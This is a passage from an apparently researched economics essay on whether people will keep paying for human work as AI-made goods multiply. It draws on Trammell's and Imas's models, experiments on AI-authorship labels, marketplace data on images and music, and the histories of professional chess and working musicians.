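Other things will stay scarce along with human work while machine goods multiply. Besides beaches and artifacts, Trammell lists raw materials, cleared flight paths for private jets, products under patent, and inventions so new that nobody can mass-produce them yet. If richer buyers bid up the prices of these too, the owners of mines and patents would receive some of the money that went to workers in Trammell's example, though not necessarily most of it.

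Spending on some machine-made goods may hold up however plentiful they become, because buyers need more of them than their rivals have. Trammell calls these contest goods and counts weapons, cybersecurity, advertising and legal services among them. Suppose two companies are suing each other and each uses ten AI lawyers. If both move to twenty, neither has a better chance of winning, but neither can safely go back to ten on its own. In the simplest case, only a company's fraction of the total matters, so doubling the number of AI lawyers halves what each one is worth and total spending on them stays the same. This would keep labor's share from ever approaching 100%, though it would not have to fall to zero.

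Other contests may take a falling or rising share of income. Once both sides in a lawsuit have examined every document, further spending may not change who wins, and legal services would then take a falling share. In a war between very large armies, the bigger one may win almost every time. An extra robot soldier would then be worth as much to a general with a million as to one with a thousand, and military spending could take an ever larger share.

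A few people may also want things they could never have enough of. Trammell's main example is philanthropy. Someone who wanted as much happiness in the world as possible, and could turn each new machine into a happy artificial mind, would value the millionth machine as highly as the first. Someone who wanted to live as long as possible might never have enough either. Even if everyone else loved concerts, these people could end up determining labor's share because, like people who compete to be the richest, they would save more than their neighbors.

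In the conversation with Patel, Imas replied that great industrialists have usually spent their fortunes eventually, on libraries for example, and that they all die. Trammell agreed that heirs and foundations had broken up past fortunes but thought that people who lived forever might keep theirs growing. Imas accepted that living forever would make a difference. If owners still die, their fortunes will keep growing only if heirs or trusts continue to reinvest them.

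### The cost of an hour with a person

Trammell's argument about time would apply even if human work were free. Today, customers can enjoy most of what workers produce, such as a shirt, without spending time with them. But if human contact is the only reason left to hire people, customers usually have to be there for it, and they give up whatever else they could have done with that time. As the alternatives improve, they give up more. Few people today would commute on a slow horse even if the ride were free, and Trammell expects rich passengers to turn down free rides with human drivers once driverless taxis are good enough.

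The essay for Forethought expresses this with a second formula:

$$u = (1 - L)\,N(1 - e^{-K}) + L$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of her time that a person spends on a human-intrinsic good, $K$ is the quantity of machine goods she has, and $N$ is their quality. If she gave all her time to the human good, it would be worth 1 to her. If she gave all her time to machine goods, they would be worth $N(1 - e^{-K})$, which rises toward $N$ as they become plentiful. With $N = 2$, she chooses as follows:

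| Machine goods ($K$) | Value of all her time with machine goods | Value of all her time with the human good | Time she gives the human good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1 | All |
| 0.69 | 1.00 | 1 | Any amount, as both are equally good |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1 | None |

By $K = 1$ she has given up the human good completely, although it is free and she enjoys it as much as ever, and she would return to it only if someone paid her. If $N$ were 1 or less, she would never give it up.

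The switch is this abrupt only because, in the formula, her hundredth hour with the human good is as enjoyable as her first. Most people like some variety. If the value of her time with the human good were $2\sqrt{L}$ instead of $L$, the first hours would be worth the most, and she would always spend some time on it. With plentiful machine goods, she would give the human good a quarter of her time at $N = 2$ and 1% at $N = 10$.

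Those few hours could still be expensive. Someone with more machine-made goods than she can use might give up many of them for one evening of live music, so people could spend less time but more money on human performers. Labor's share can vanish only if machine alternatives become so good that even the best human hour seems a waste, or if people keep finding new machine-made goods that they want.

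Objects take less of a buyer's time than services do. A handmade mug, for example, takes no longer to drink from than any other mug. But Trammell argues that appetite, energy and space at home are also limited, so a dinner cooked by a person takes the place of a better one a machine could have cooked. Producers could avoid this problem by adding a trivial human step to an automated product, but Trammell doubts that a single human stitch in a machine-made sweater would satisfy much of the desire for a human touch.

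Trammell's argument requires only that machines offer something people would rather spend the evening on, not that they provide the same experience. People spend much more in total on films than on live theater, for example, though the experience is different and a theater ticket often costs more. One reader of the essay objected that driverless taxis are a misleading comparison, because a tantra workshop led by a robot would not be a tantra workshop at all. That may be true, but people could still give up tantra workshops for something else that machines provide.

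### New goods and the rising ceiling

Trammell's original example has a fixed list of machine goods. If the list grows, human work's share of spending could fall, as the history of soda in the United States illustrates. Original Coke fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, even though Americans came to drink many times more soda per person and the Coca-Cola Company could limit its output to the most profitable quantity, as workers could if they all belonged to a single union. If Coke and 7Up had been the only sodas, and the supply of 7Up had grown without limit while that of Coke stayed fixed, drinkers would have had all the 7Up they wanted and spent a growing share of their money on Coke. But producers had little reason to make ever more 7Up when they could sell new drinks instead.

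One could reply that a Coke drinker mostly wants a pleasant drink, which a rival can supply, while some buyers of human work want a person. Trammell answers that every product has an identity that nothing else can share. Some drinkers pay extra for ale brewed by Trappist monks or for champagne from Champagne, but this loyalty has not stopped new drinks from gaining market share.

Trammell makes the same point about whole economies by imagining economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They notice that people will one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song will always need a singer, and conclude that singers will eventually receive nearly all spending. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of it, because people invented new goods, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses, cheeses and yurts could replace.

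In mathematical terms, there is a ceiling on how much satisfaction machine goods can give, but inventions raise it. If $N$ now stands for that ceiling, satisfaction is

$$u = N(1 - e^{-K/N}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

With human work fixed at $L = 1$, the labor share depends on whether the ceiling stays where it is or rises along with the quantity of machine goods:

| Machine goods ($K$) | Labor share if $N$ stays at 10 | Labor share if $N$ rises in step with $K$ |
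|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

People's preference for human work is equally strong in both columns. The second column counts only spending on finished goods. Including payments to the owners of the machines that invent those goods would lower labor's share further.

Labor's share could still fall if the ceiling rose more slowly than this. If new ideas became harder to find, Trammell expects people would put more of their machines into research. Income would then shift from making goods to inventing them, but human workers would not receive it in either case. Labor's share would recover only if extra machines, including those doing research, raised satisfaction more slowly than a logarithm.

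Spending on a product can rise or fall as the product becomes plentiful, as the history of computing shows. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that computing makes up a falling share of the economy. In Trammell's pessimistic version of Moore's law (the rule that computing power gets cheaper at a steady rate), the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. But Patel also reported in June 2026 that an H100, a chip for running AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better technology was available. AI had given people a new use for computing, and demand exceeded even the growing supply.

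People will invent new human services too, such as new sports and kinds of performance. Trammell expects fewer of these than new machine-made things, because human services are limited to what people can do, while the range of things machines could make is practically unlimited. This seems right for entertainment and products, but less obviously so for friendship or care, where buyers may not be looking for novelty.

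### What happened to labor-intensive goods

In the United States, rising incomes and better machines have already pushed labor's share of the economy in opposite directions. Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, calculated the labor share of 362 goods and services along their whole supply chains, so the figure for a shirt includes the pay of the people who made the cloth. The purchases of households at the 90th percentile of income had a labor share 6 to 8 percentage points higher than those of households at the 10th percentile. If nothing else had changed, rising incomes would therefore have raised labor's share of the economy.

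Instead, the share fell by 5.3 points between 1982 and 2007. It fell most for goods that took a lot of equipment to produce. Equipment prices, adjusted for quality, were dropping by 6.3% a year, and Hubmer concludes that firms replaced workers with the cheaper machines. In Hubmer's model, rising incomes offset this replacement until the early 1980s, when equipment prices began to fall faster.

Trammell sees this as a modern version of what happened in Mongolia, and suggests that each of the 362 goods is a changing collection of products, with the newer ones depending more on machinery. That is possible, but Hubmer's model has a fixed list of goods and attributes the decline to cheaper equipment, so it does not test the effect of new goods.

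The study also doesn't measure demand for human-intrinsic goods, since a labor-intensive product may have needed many workers whom its buyers never saw. Hubmer (2023), in *Supplement to “The Race Between Preferences and Technology”*, found that the tendency of richer people to buy labor-intensive goods almost disappeared when the data distinguished only between manufacturing and services, rather than between more detailed categories, because the two sectors had similar labor shares. The long shift of spending toward services is therefore weak evidence that workers will receive a larger share of that spending.

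### What today's rich can tell us

Imas and Trammell draw different lessons from Hubmer. Imas concludes from the study that growth can move spending toward labor-intensive goods even while technology lowers the overall labor share. Imas also points to today's billionaires, who can afford any machine-made product but spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and food prepared by hand. Everyone else might choose the same things as they get richer.

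Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that being richer than one's contemporaries differs from living in a richer age. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, and they spend almost nothing on human performers. Trammell compared an American earning $40,000 in 2026 with someone in medieval England who had 40 times the average income. The medieval person's spending on human service would be a poor guide to the American's, because the American can buy many things that did not exist in the Middle Ages. What billionaires buy today may be just as poor a guide to what ordinary people will buy in the future.

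Imas answered that medieval buyers had no cheap automated substitutes, whereas rich people today do and still favor human service. Imas also thought Trammell was wrong to measure performers, who are only a small part of the relational sector. Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share of spending may have risen over the centuries and could keep rising. But Trammell still did not consider today's billionaires a better guide, because they too can choose only among things that already exist.

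Trammell and Imas agree that machines will bring new kinds of goods and that the labor share may fall. They disagree about whether those goods will attract spending faster than richer buyers turn toward human service. Trammell expects that they will, which would push the labor share toward zero. Imas doubts it, largely because so many ordinary service jobs have a human part that customers may value. The habits of the rich show that some demand for human work survives alongside cheap substitutes, but we can't tell from them how buyers will respond to products that nobody has invented.

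In the later conversation with Patel, Imas said the relational argument works only if "a human is not a horse". People valued horses for transport and replaced them when something better became available. Human workers will fare differently only if, in enough jobs, customers value the result less when a machine provides it.

### Wages that stop at the cost of computing

Labor's share of the economy can shrink without pay falling. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. Under those assumptions, nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same job.

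Restrepo distinguishes work that economic growth depends on, such as energy production and science, from work that it doesn't, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance. Machines eventually take on all the essential work, though people may still work alongside them. People may keep some of the inessential work entirely to themselves, because the computing power needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere. Their wages stay below the cost of that computing, since otherwise firms would automate the work.

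Suppose replacing all human workers would take 100 units of computing. If the economy has 100 units, workers can earn at most half of all income. With 900 units they can earn at most 10%, and with 9,900 at most 1%, even if their pay never falls. Restrepo shows that if labor and computing are the only scarce resources, total wages will be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave the AI economy, work as they had before, and produce more than they were being paid.

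This model allows for human-intrinsic goods only if enough computing can make up for the missing person. Restrepo asks whether an anxious patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skills of the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. Many patients might not, because they want to feel better. But a better robot wouldn't satisfy a football fan who wants to watch people play. If no amount of computing can replace the human players, the model doesn't cap their wages and Restrepo's proof no longer applies. Labor's share could still fall, but only if spending on everything else grew faster than spending on human work.

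The model also leaves out satiation. It assumes that in the long run each extra unit of computing adds the same amount to output, so another machine good never becomes almost worthless to people. Trammell, like Restrepo, expects the labor share to fall, but criticizes economists for combining everything people buy into one quantity called "output", because this makes it easy to overlook how valuable human work could become when other goods are plentiful.

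### Why the share might stop above zero

Restrepo assumes that computing will grow without limit. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to an essay by Trammell and Patel, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that people would keep paying for so many machines. Savers may want to earn 3 to 5% a year after depreciation. If returns fall below that as machines become plentiful, the stock of machines will stop growing, and labor might still receive 30 to 50% of income. Rapid progress makes this more likely, because equipment becomes obsolete sooner and investors have to recover its cost faster.

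For the labor share to fall, machines need only be able to replace workers easily as the machines accumulate. A fall to near zero requires much more. According to Albrecht, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people or investment must stay worthwhile forever. Albrecht allows that savers who grow more patient as they get richer would accept lower returns, as Trammell's tireless savers might.

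Trammell is also less certain than the formulas may suggest. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell offers "a collection of arguments of varying rigor" and concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the decline of the labor share without reversing it. Trammell grants that people may remain preferable to anything machines can invent simply because they are human. Even a quintillion-dollar effort to design entertainers with personalities and artificial weaknesses might not produce any that audiences prefer to the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. In June 2026, Trammell told Patel that people would most likely keep spending a negligible share of their money on performers, but that it "could go either way".

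## What experiments and markets show about paying for human work

Trammell and Imas disagree about future buyers, whom nobody can observe, but researchers have measured the taste for human work among today's buyers in three ways. In a blind comparison, people judge human and machine versions without knowing which is which. In a label experiment, everyone sees the same object and researchers vary only what they say about its maker, so any difference in ratings or offers is a human premium. Market studies record what people buy when both kinds of work are on sale.

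People can prefer a machine's work in a blind comparison and still give it a lower rating when it is labeled as AI-made. Suppose readers who see no labels give a machine's poem 7 out of 10 and a poet's poem 6. If the label "written by AI" lowers a poem's rating by half a point, readers who see the labels will still prefer the machine's poem, by 6.5 to 6. They will prefer the poet's poem only if the label lowers the rating by more than a full point.

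In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) cite a study in which readers rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, but rated the poems that AI had actually written higher than the human ones. Abel and Johnson also cite several studies in which people tended to prefer AI pictures to human ones when neither was labeled.

Many people may not know they have such preferences. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that viewers of unlabeled pictures tended to believe that humans had made the ones they liked, whether or not that was true. Someone could therefore choose mostly AI pictures and sincerely say they prefer human art.

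### What a label does to ratings

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found that people rate creative writing lower when they believe that an AI model wrote it or helped to write it. They traced the effect to a feeling that such writing is less authentic. They ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, using both ChatGPT's writing and prizewinning human stories. According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research, ratings fell by 6.2% on average, and none of the methods they tried for reducing the drop worked.

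That drop is small, at 0.24 standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary from person to person. If one random reader believes a person wrote a story and another believes an AI did, the first will give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

People show a similar bias when judging visual art. According to PsyPost, De Rooij combined 191 measurements from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. Viewers in these experiments saw some art labeled as AI-made and other art labeled as human-made or not labeled.

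Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* that the bias against AI persisted when the AI had only assisted a human artist. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers showed people 14 minor works by well-known painters, including Gauguin and Warhol, and 14 AI imitations of such styles. People in a pretest generally could not tell the two kinds apart. Viewers gave the human partner more credit for a collaboration after first considering art made by AI alone. This matters for the relational sector because many of its workers would probably use machines for part of the job.

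### Which goods people want a person to make

Whether a person does the work matters more for some purchases than for others. In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed. The students read that a person and a robot supervised by a person would produce identical results. On a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (person), their average preference was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for having one removed.

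In another of their studies, 201 people imagined buying glasses that were the same price whether humans or robots made them. They preferred human-made frames, with an average of 4.47 on a similar scale, but had no clear preference about the lenses. The lens average was 3.69, slightly on the human side of the midpoint, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Knowledge at Wharton later reported that participants preferred machine-made lenses, which this result doesn't support.

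Granulo and colleagues attribute the pattern to symbolic value. People use frames and tattoos to express something about themselves, so they want them to be unusual, and they associate human work with uniqueness and robots with identical copies. A 2015 paper on the "handmade effect" by Fuchs and two other colleagues had proposed a different explanation, love, and found that buyers prefer handmade products in situations that involve feelings of love. Granulo and colleagues therefore tested whether love also explained the preference for human-made frames, but only the wish for something unique did.

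People can value human work even when the maker never touches the product. In a third study, 322 people imagined being doctors and chose between two printed posters of a skull, one described as designed by a human and the other by an algorithm. Swapping the descriptions but not the pictures moved the average answer by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale when the poster was for decoration, but by only 1.1 points when it was for explaining anatomy to patients.

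Nobody in these studies bought anything. Puntoni said in a radio interview reported by Knowledge at Wharton that people will pay more for the human touch in symbolic goods. But someone who picks human-made frames when the prices are equal may not pay even a dollar more for them.

Imas and the researcher Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints. They varied the amount of AI contribution stated in the description and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas attributes the difference to a feeling that work involving AI can always be reproduced, however few copies exist.

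Imas gives no sample size. The two percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not how much more buyers pay for human-made work. To calculate that premium, we have to assume what each kind of print would sell for in a large edition. If both would sell for $50, the only copy of a human-made print would sell for $72 and the only copy of an AI-made one for $60.50, a premium of 19%. The premium would be larger if buyers also paid more for the human-made print in a large edition.

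### When buyers spend their own money

In surveys, most people say they would pay a premium for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. But survey respondents don't have to spend any money, and people behave differently when they do.

Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans the beginning of a short story that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants thought Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had. To read the ending, they could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of typing work. A random draw then set the amount required, as in the first T-shirt experiment by Imas and Madarász.

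The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, about as much as in the larger set of experiments. But it lowered the average offer by only 0.2 cents, from about 18 cents, and the average offer of work by a few seconds. Neither drop was statistically significant. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, those who had seen the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who thought Brown was the author, but offered about as much for its ending.

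Participants made their offers halfway through the story, when many probably wanted to know how it ended. A bookstore customer sees the author's name before starting to read, and might never pick up a book by an AI. The offers were also private, so nobody could use them to show support for human writers.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested labels on products that really did have different designers. They built a small market for computer games in which participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI designed competing games by itself. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a finished game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from. A random price again decided whether they bought it.

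In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for human designers' games. The human designers could test and improve their games over three rounds, while the AI had only one attempt. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative.

Labelling each game as human-designed or AI-designed hardly changed how much more buyers offered for the AI's games. Across the studies, the difference was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. Buyers who saw no labels had not guessed the designers, since they thought the AI's games were as likely to be human-designed as the human ones. Those who saw labels remembered them correctly for 92.8% of games. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

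But the experiment could have missed a modest premium. The labels reduced the AI's advantage by 0.8 cents, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents. The true premium could therefore be zero, or 6 cents on a 37-cent game, about a sixth of the price.

The human label was also weak, because an AI had written the code for every game. If any AI involvement makes work seem less authentic, buyers may have seen little difference between a person directing an AI and an AI working alone. Conlon and Schwardmann add that their results may not extend to markets with stars, such as music and books, and that buyers might care more about a designer they knew.

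### What happened when marketplaces admitted AI work

In December 2022, one of the largest stock-image websites announced that it would let artists sell AI-made pictures. The site requires labels on them and charges the same price for all its images. It doesn't allow AI pictures in some categories, such as images containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the categories that opened to AI with those that stayed closed, which helps separate the effect of AI from changes across the whole site.

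More recent estimates from the project, which Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented in May, show a bigger market with fewer human artists in it:

| | All images | Non-AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |

For every 100 images sold before the change, about 182 sold afterwards, of which 72 were non-AI. The human share of sales therefore fell from 100% to about 40%. Of the 110 AI sales, 28 replaced sales of human work and 82 were new business. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, since the 2025 paper had put the increase in total sales at 39% and the loss of non-AI artists at 23%.

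Buyers could see which images were AI-made and saved no money by choosing them. Any premium they placed on human work was too small to outweigh what many of them liked about the AI images. But these buyers are mostly businesses, bloggers and journalists who need a picture, such as one of a woman filling up her car, to illustrate something rather than to express who they are. The studies of tattoos and glasses would also predict a small premium for this kind of use.

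Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a similar decline on Pixiv, a website for anime- and manga-style art. Illustrators who did not rely on AI posted much less after a prominent image generator launched, and those who drew characters from franchises popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. Illustrators facing more AI competition also avoided the tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next. Better image generators could remove that protection, since it doesn't depend on readers wanting a human artist.

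Buyers on a marketplace for 3D models have tended to prefer human-made ones because they want high quality, according to Fortune (2026). Better machines could remove that advantage.

Music seems to be going the other way. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that in October the streaming service received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, yet such tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If 85% of AI streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up less than half a percent of all streams.

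Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. New uploads also compete with decades of familiar music, and most new songs by people probably get few plays too. The low number of plays therefore doesn't show that listeners tried AI music and rejected it.

Listeners seem to accept AI music more readily when they don't know what it is. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people could not tell the difference, according to Deezer. In an eight-country Ipsos survey for Deezer (2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their library. One track is not much, and these are different groups, but many listeners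 must have saved AI songs without realizing it.

In the same survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and Deezer plans to offer such a filter before the end of 2026. The number of people who use it will be better evidence than the survey, but it will not show what they would pay.

### How much cheaper a machine's version has to be

The evidence so far suggests a human premium close to zero for stock images, short computer games and the rest of a story that someone has already started. The premium is probably larger for things that people use to express themselves or value for being unique. The only estimate in money for such goods is the 19% premium for the art prints, which holds only if human and AI prints would be worth the same in a large edition.

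If a buyer would pay up to $72 for a unique print by an artist and up to $60.50 for a unique print by a machine, the human premium is $11.50. If the artist charges $60, the buyer will choose the machine's print once it costs less than $48.50, a 19% discount. If the buyer also likes the machine's picture 10% better before seeing any labels, a discount of about 9% is enough. In the market for games, AI work needed no discount, since buyers who saw the labels still offered 6 cents more for it.

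Discounts on machine-made work are likely to be much larger than these. Suppose the artist's $60 price covers $10 of materials and two and a half hours of work at $20 an hour, while the machine's print costs only the $10 of materials. To compete with a $10 print, the artist could charge at most $21.50, leaving $11.50 for the work, or $4.60 an hour. Earning $20 an hour would take a premium of $50, or 83% of what the machine's print is worth to the buyer.

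The $11.50 could grow as people get richer, just like the price of human work in Trammell's example, where consumers had nearly enough machine-made goods. Experiments can't measure how large that effect would be, because their participants still have many other uses for their money.

The average premium can also be low when a few buyers would pay much more. If 95 of 100 people would pay nothing extra for the artist's print and the other five would pay $60 extra, the average premium would be $3, but the artist could still sell five prints with the $60 premium. Asking people about their values may not be a good way to find those five. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, even the participants who said that human writing was worth more to them did not pay more for it.

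## Chess and live music: where people kept their audience

Experiments on what buyers will pay usually end within an hour. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for almost thirty years, and musicians have competed with machines for more than a century, so their history is a better guide to what audiences do in the long run.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov had wondered whether sponsors, journalists and professional tournaments would lose interest if the world's best player were a machine.

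For a time, Kasparov hoped that people would stay useful as the machine's partners. In 1998 he played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters with their own computers. But chess programs, or engines, kept improving until a human partner had little or nothing to add. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game in less than a day, played 100 games against one of the strongest engines without a loss.

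Chess ratings show how far behind people now are. If your opponent's rating is $D$ points above yours, your expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2882, in 2014, while the best engines have ratings above 3600. A gap of 750 points gives the weaker player an expected score of $E \approx 0.013$ per game, equivalent to about two or three draws and no wins in a hundred games. This estimate is approximate because engine ratings come mainly from games between engines.

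Yet far more people play chess online than a few years ago. Chess.com had 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Those totals include people who signed up once and never came back, so daily users are a more informative measure. CVC, an investor in the site, puts them at 10 million. Most of these people could play a machine at any hour, but they also want human opponents. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that they played about 23 million games against one another on 17 February 2026 alone.

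Prize money has a more mixed record. World Chess reports a prize fund of $2.5 million for the November 2026 world title match in Geneva between Gukesh Dommaraju of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. That is the minimum the International Chess Federation, FIDE, had asked for. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, seven years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. After inflation, the prize for the top match has fallen by about two thirds since then.

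Other events have added to what the best players can win. Carlsen won $250,000 in 2025 when chess joined the Esports World Cup, a festival of competitive video gaming. In February 2026, eight grandmasters competed for $300,000 at a new world championship in freestyle chess, which FIDE (2026) runs with a private company. Freestyle games begin with the back-row pieces shuffled, so openings memorized with an engine give players little help.

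### Who watches the engines

Chess engines have their own tournaments, which anyone can watch online for free. The engines play much better than any person, but these events usually draw hundreds or a few thousand viewers at a time. In 2020, tens of thousands watched PogChamps, a Chess.com tournament for internet celebrities, many of whom were beginners. The comparison is imperfect because the celebrities brought their own fans, but it suggests that strong moves are not the main thing viewers want.

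Spectators of human chess still use engines heavily. The official broadcast from Geneva has AI tools that predict the next move and estimate each player's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Better engines have made human games easier to enjoy, because an amateur can see at once that a champion has blundered.

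Chess might be unusual, so the Asian board game Go is a useful comparison. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, four games to one in 2016. Lee retired three years later, partly because he could no longer be the best even if he beat every other person. But sponsors kept paying for professional tournaments. The Ing Cup, one of the richest, still paid its winner $400,000 in 2024.

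That was also the first prize in 1988, so inflation has cut its value by more than half, mostly before AlphaGo. The number of Go players in Japan had been falling for decades. Professional Go has survived superhuman machines, as chess has, but without a similar boom. The growth of chess therefore probably owes more to things such as the pandemic, online streaming and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* than to a general tendency to value a skill more once machines have mastered it.

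### How many people live from playing

Very few of the people who love chess pay anyone to play it. Maurice Ashley, a grandmaster and commentator, said in The Chess Drum's *Can you make a living playing chess?* (2019) that grandmasters have to combine coaching, books, lectures and commentary. "You can't make a living if you only play," he said. According to Dot Esports, more than 75 grandmasters competed for a first prize of €4,000 at the 2017 European Rapid Championship, and each spent about €500 to take part, or more than €37,000 in total.

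*How Much Does a Chess Grandmaster Make?*, a post on the chess site Lichess, puts the threshold for making a living from play at a rating of 2700, but makes an exception for weaker grandmasters in a few countries with low living costs and good prizes. In recent years, some 30 to 40 players have been rated that high at any one time. A few hundred have been above 2600, and some of them have income from team leagues or national federations. A reasonable guess is that between 30 and 200 of the world's roughly 2,000 grandmasters live mainly from playing chess.

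The number is so small partly because chess players provide one another with human opponents for free. Almost none of those 23 million games in a day paid anyone a wage. The players' money goes mostly to the company that matches them up. Chess.com had more than $100 million in annual revenue when it had 150 million members, according to Sherwood News, and it now has fewer than 700 staff. A strong and lasting preference for people can therefore create very little paid work.

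### Why a stronger machine is not a substitute

Spectators at a title match want to know which of two people is better and to see how each copes with nerves, tiredness and the clock, and they cannot learn that by watching a stronger machine play.

Chess organizers would ban a grandmaster who secretly copied an engine's moves, even though he would play more accurately than any champion in history. This suggests testing other occupations by asking whether customers would call it cheating if the worker used a better machine. They would for sprinters, footballers, quiz contestants and entrants in a piano competition, but not for translators, accountants, radiologists and couriers, whose customers would be glad of the help.

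Some work involves a contest but still fails the test. Companies in a lawsuit, for example, want to win rather than find out who has the cleverer lawyer. Even in sport, the protection covers only the contestants. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025.

Coaching, which Ashley called a grandmaster's most consistent source of income, is not protected in this way either, because a student can train with an engine before a tournament without cheating. Many students still want a grandmaster to teach them, but their reason must be something other than the nature of the contest. So the argument from contests is strongest for the few dozen people at the top of chess and does not cover most people who earn a living from the game.

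It also doesn't address Trammell's point about time, because fans who would never watch two engines play could still leave chess for other machine-made entertainment.

### From the player piano to sound film

Live music shows whether an audience will stay when there is usually no contest to watch. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. Holes in a paper roll controlled a flow of air that pressed the keys, and a person only had to pump the pedals. In the essay for EIG, Ozimek points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists, while hardly anyone uses a player piano.

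This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the player piano also had to compete with the phonograph and the radio. Most bars today play recordings most of the time. Ozimek accepts that recordings have been stronger competition for live music than the player piano was. He finds it more telling that people will go out to hear a bad local band when they could hear the best concerts ever recorded for almost nothing.

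Cinema musicians were less fortunate. Silent films had needed live accompaniment, from a single pianist in a small town to a full orchestra in a city. *The Jazz Singer*, released in 1927, was the first full-length film with synchronized recorded music, and soon cinemas no longer needed live musicians. Musicians set up the Music Defense League, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". The campaign failed, and by common estimates about 20,000 American musicians lost their cinema jobs within a few years.

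Cinema audiences had come for the film, and the orchestra was one part of the evening. Once films came with their own music, few people would pay extra for live players. The musicians who kept their audiences were mostly those people had come to see, or those whose presence was part of the occasion.

A group's customs can matter as much as the quality of the music. American square dancing spread quickly once records became practical for dancing in the late 1940s, because a caller then needed only a sound system and a hall. Contra dancers, whose related style grew out of the 1970s folk revival, insisted on live bands and still do, though they could manage well with a recording.

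### Whether the number of musicians has halved

Ozimek's main evidence that demand survived is that more than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, more than at any other time back to 1850. A reader commenting on the essay at the Economic Innovation Group objected that the population had grown over four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there were about half as many musicians per head.

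Census figures support the arithmetic. A table from the 1900 census, which survives online as Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age Engaged In Gainful Occup*, lists 92,174 "musicians and teachers of music". The country then had 76.2 million people, according to Wikipedia's *1900 United States census*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics provides a narrower recent count, which covers musicians and singers but not composers:

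| | Number | US population | Per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians and music teachers, 1900 | 92,174 | 76 million | 12.1 |
| Musicians and composers, Ozimek's count | 200,000 | 340 million | 5.9 |
| Musicians and singers, jobs in 2018 | 187,600 | 327 million | 5.7 |
| Musicians and singers, jobs in 2024 | 169,800 | 340 million | 5.0 |

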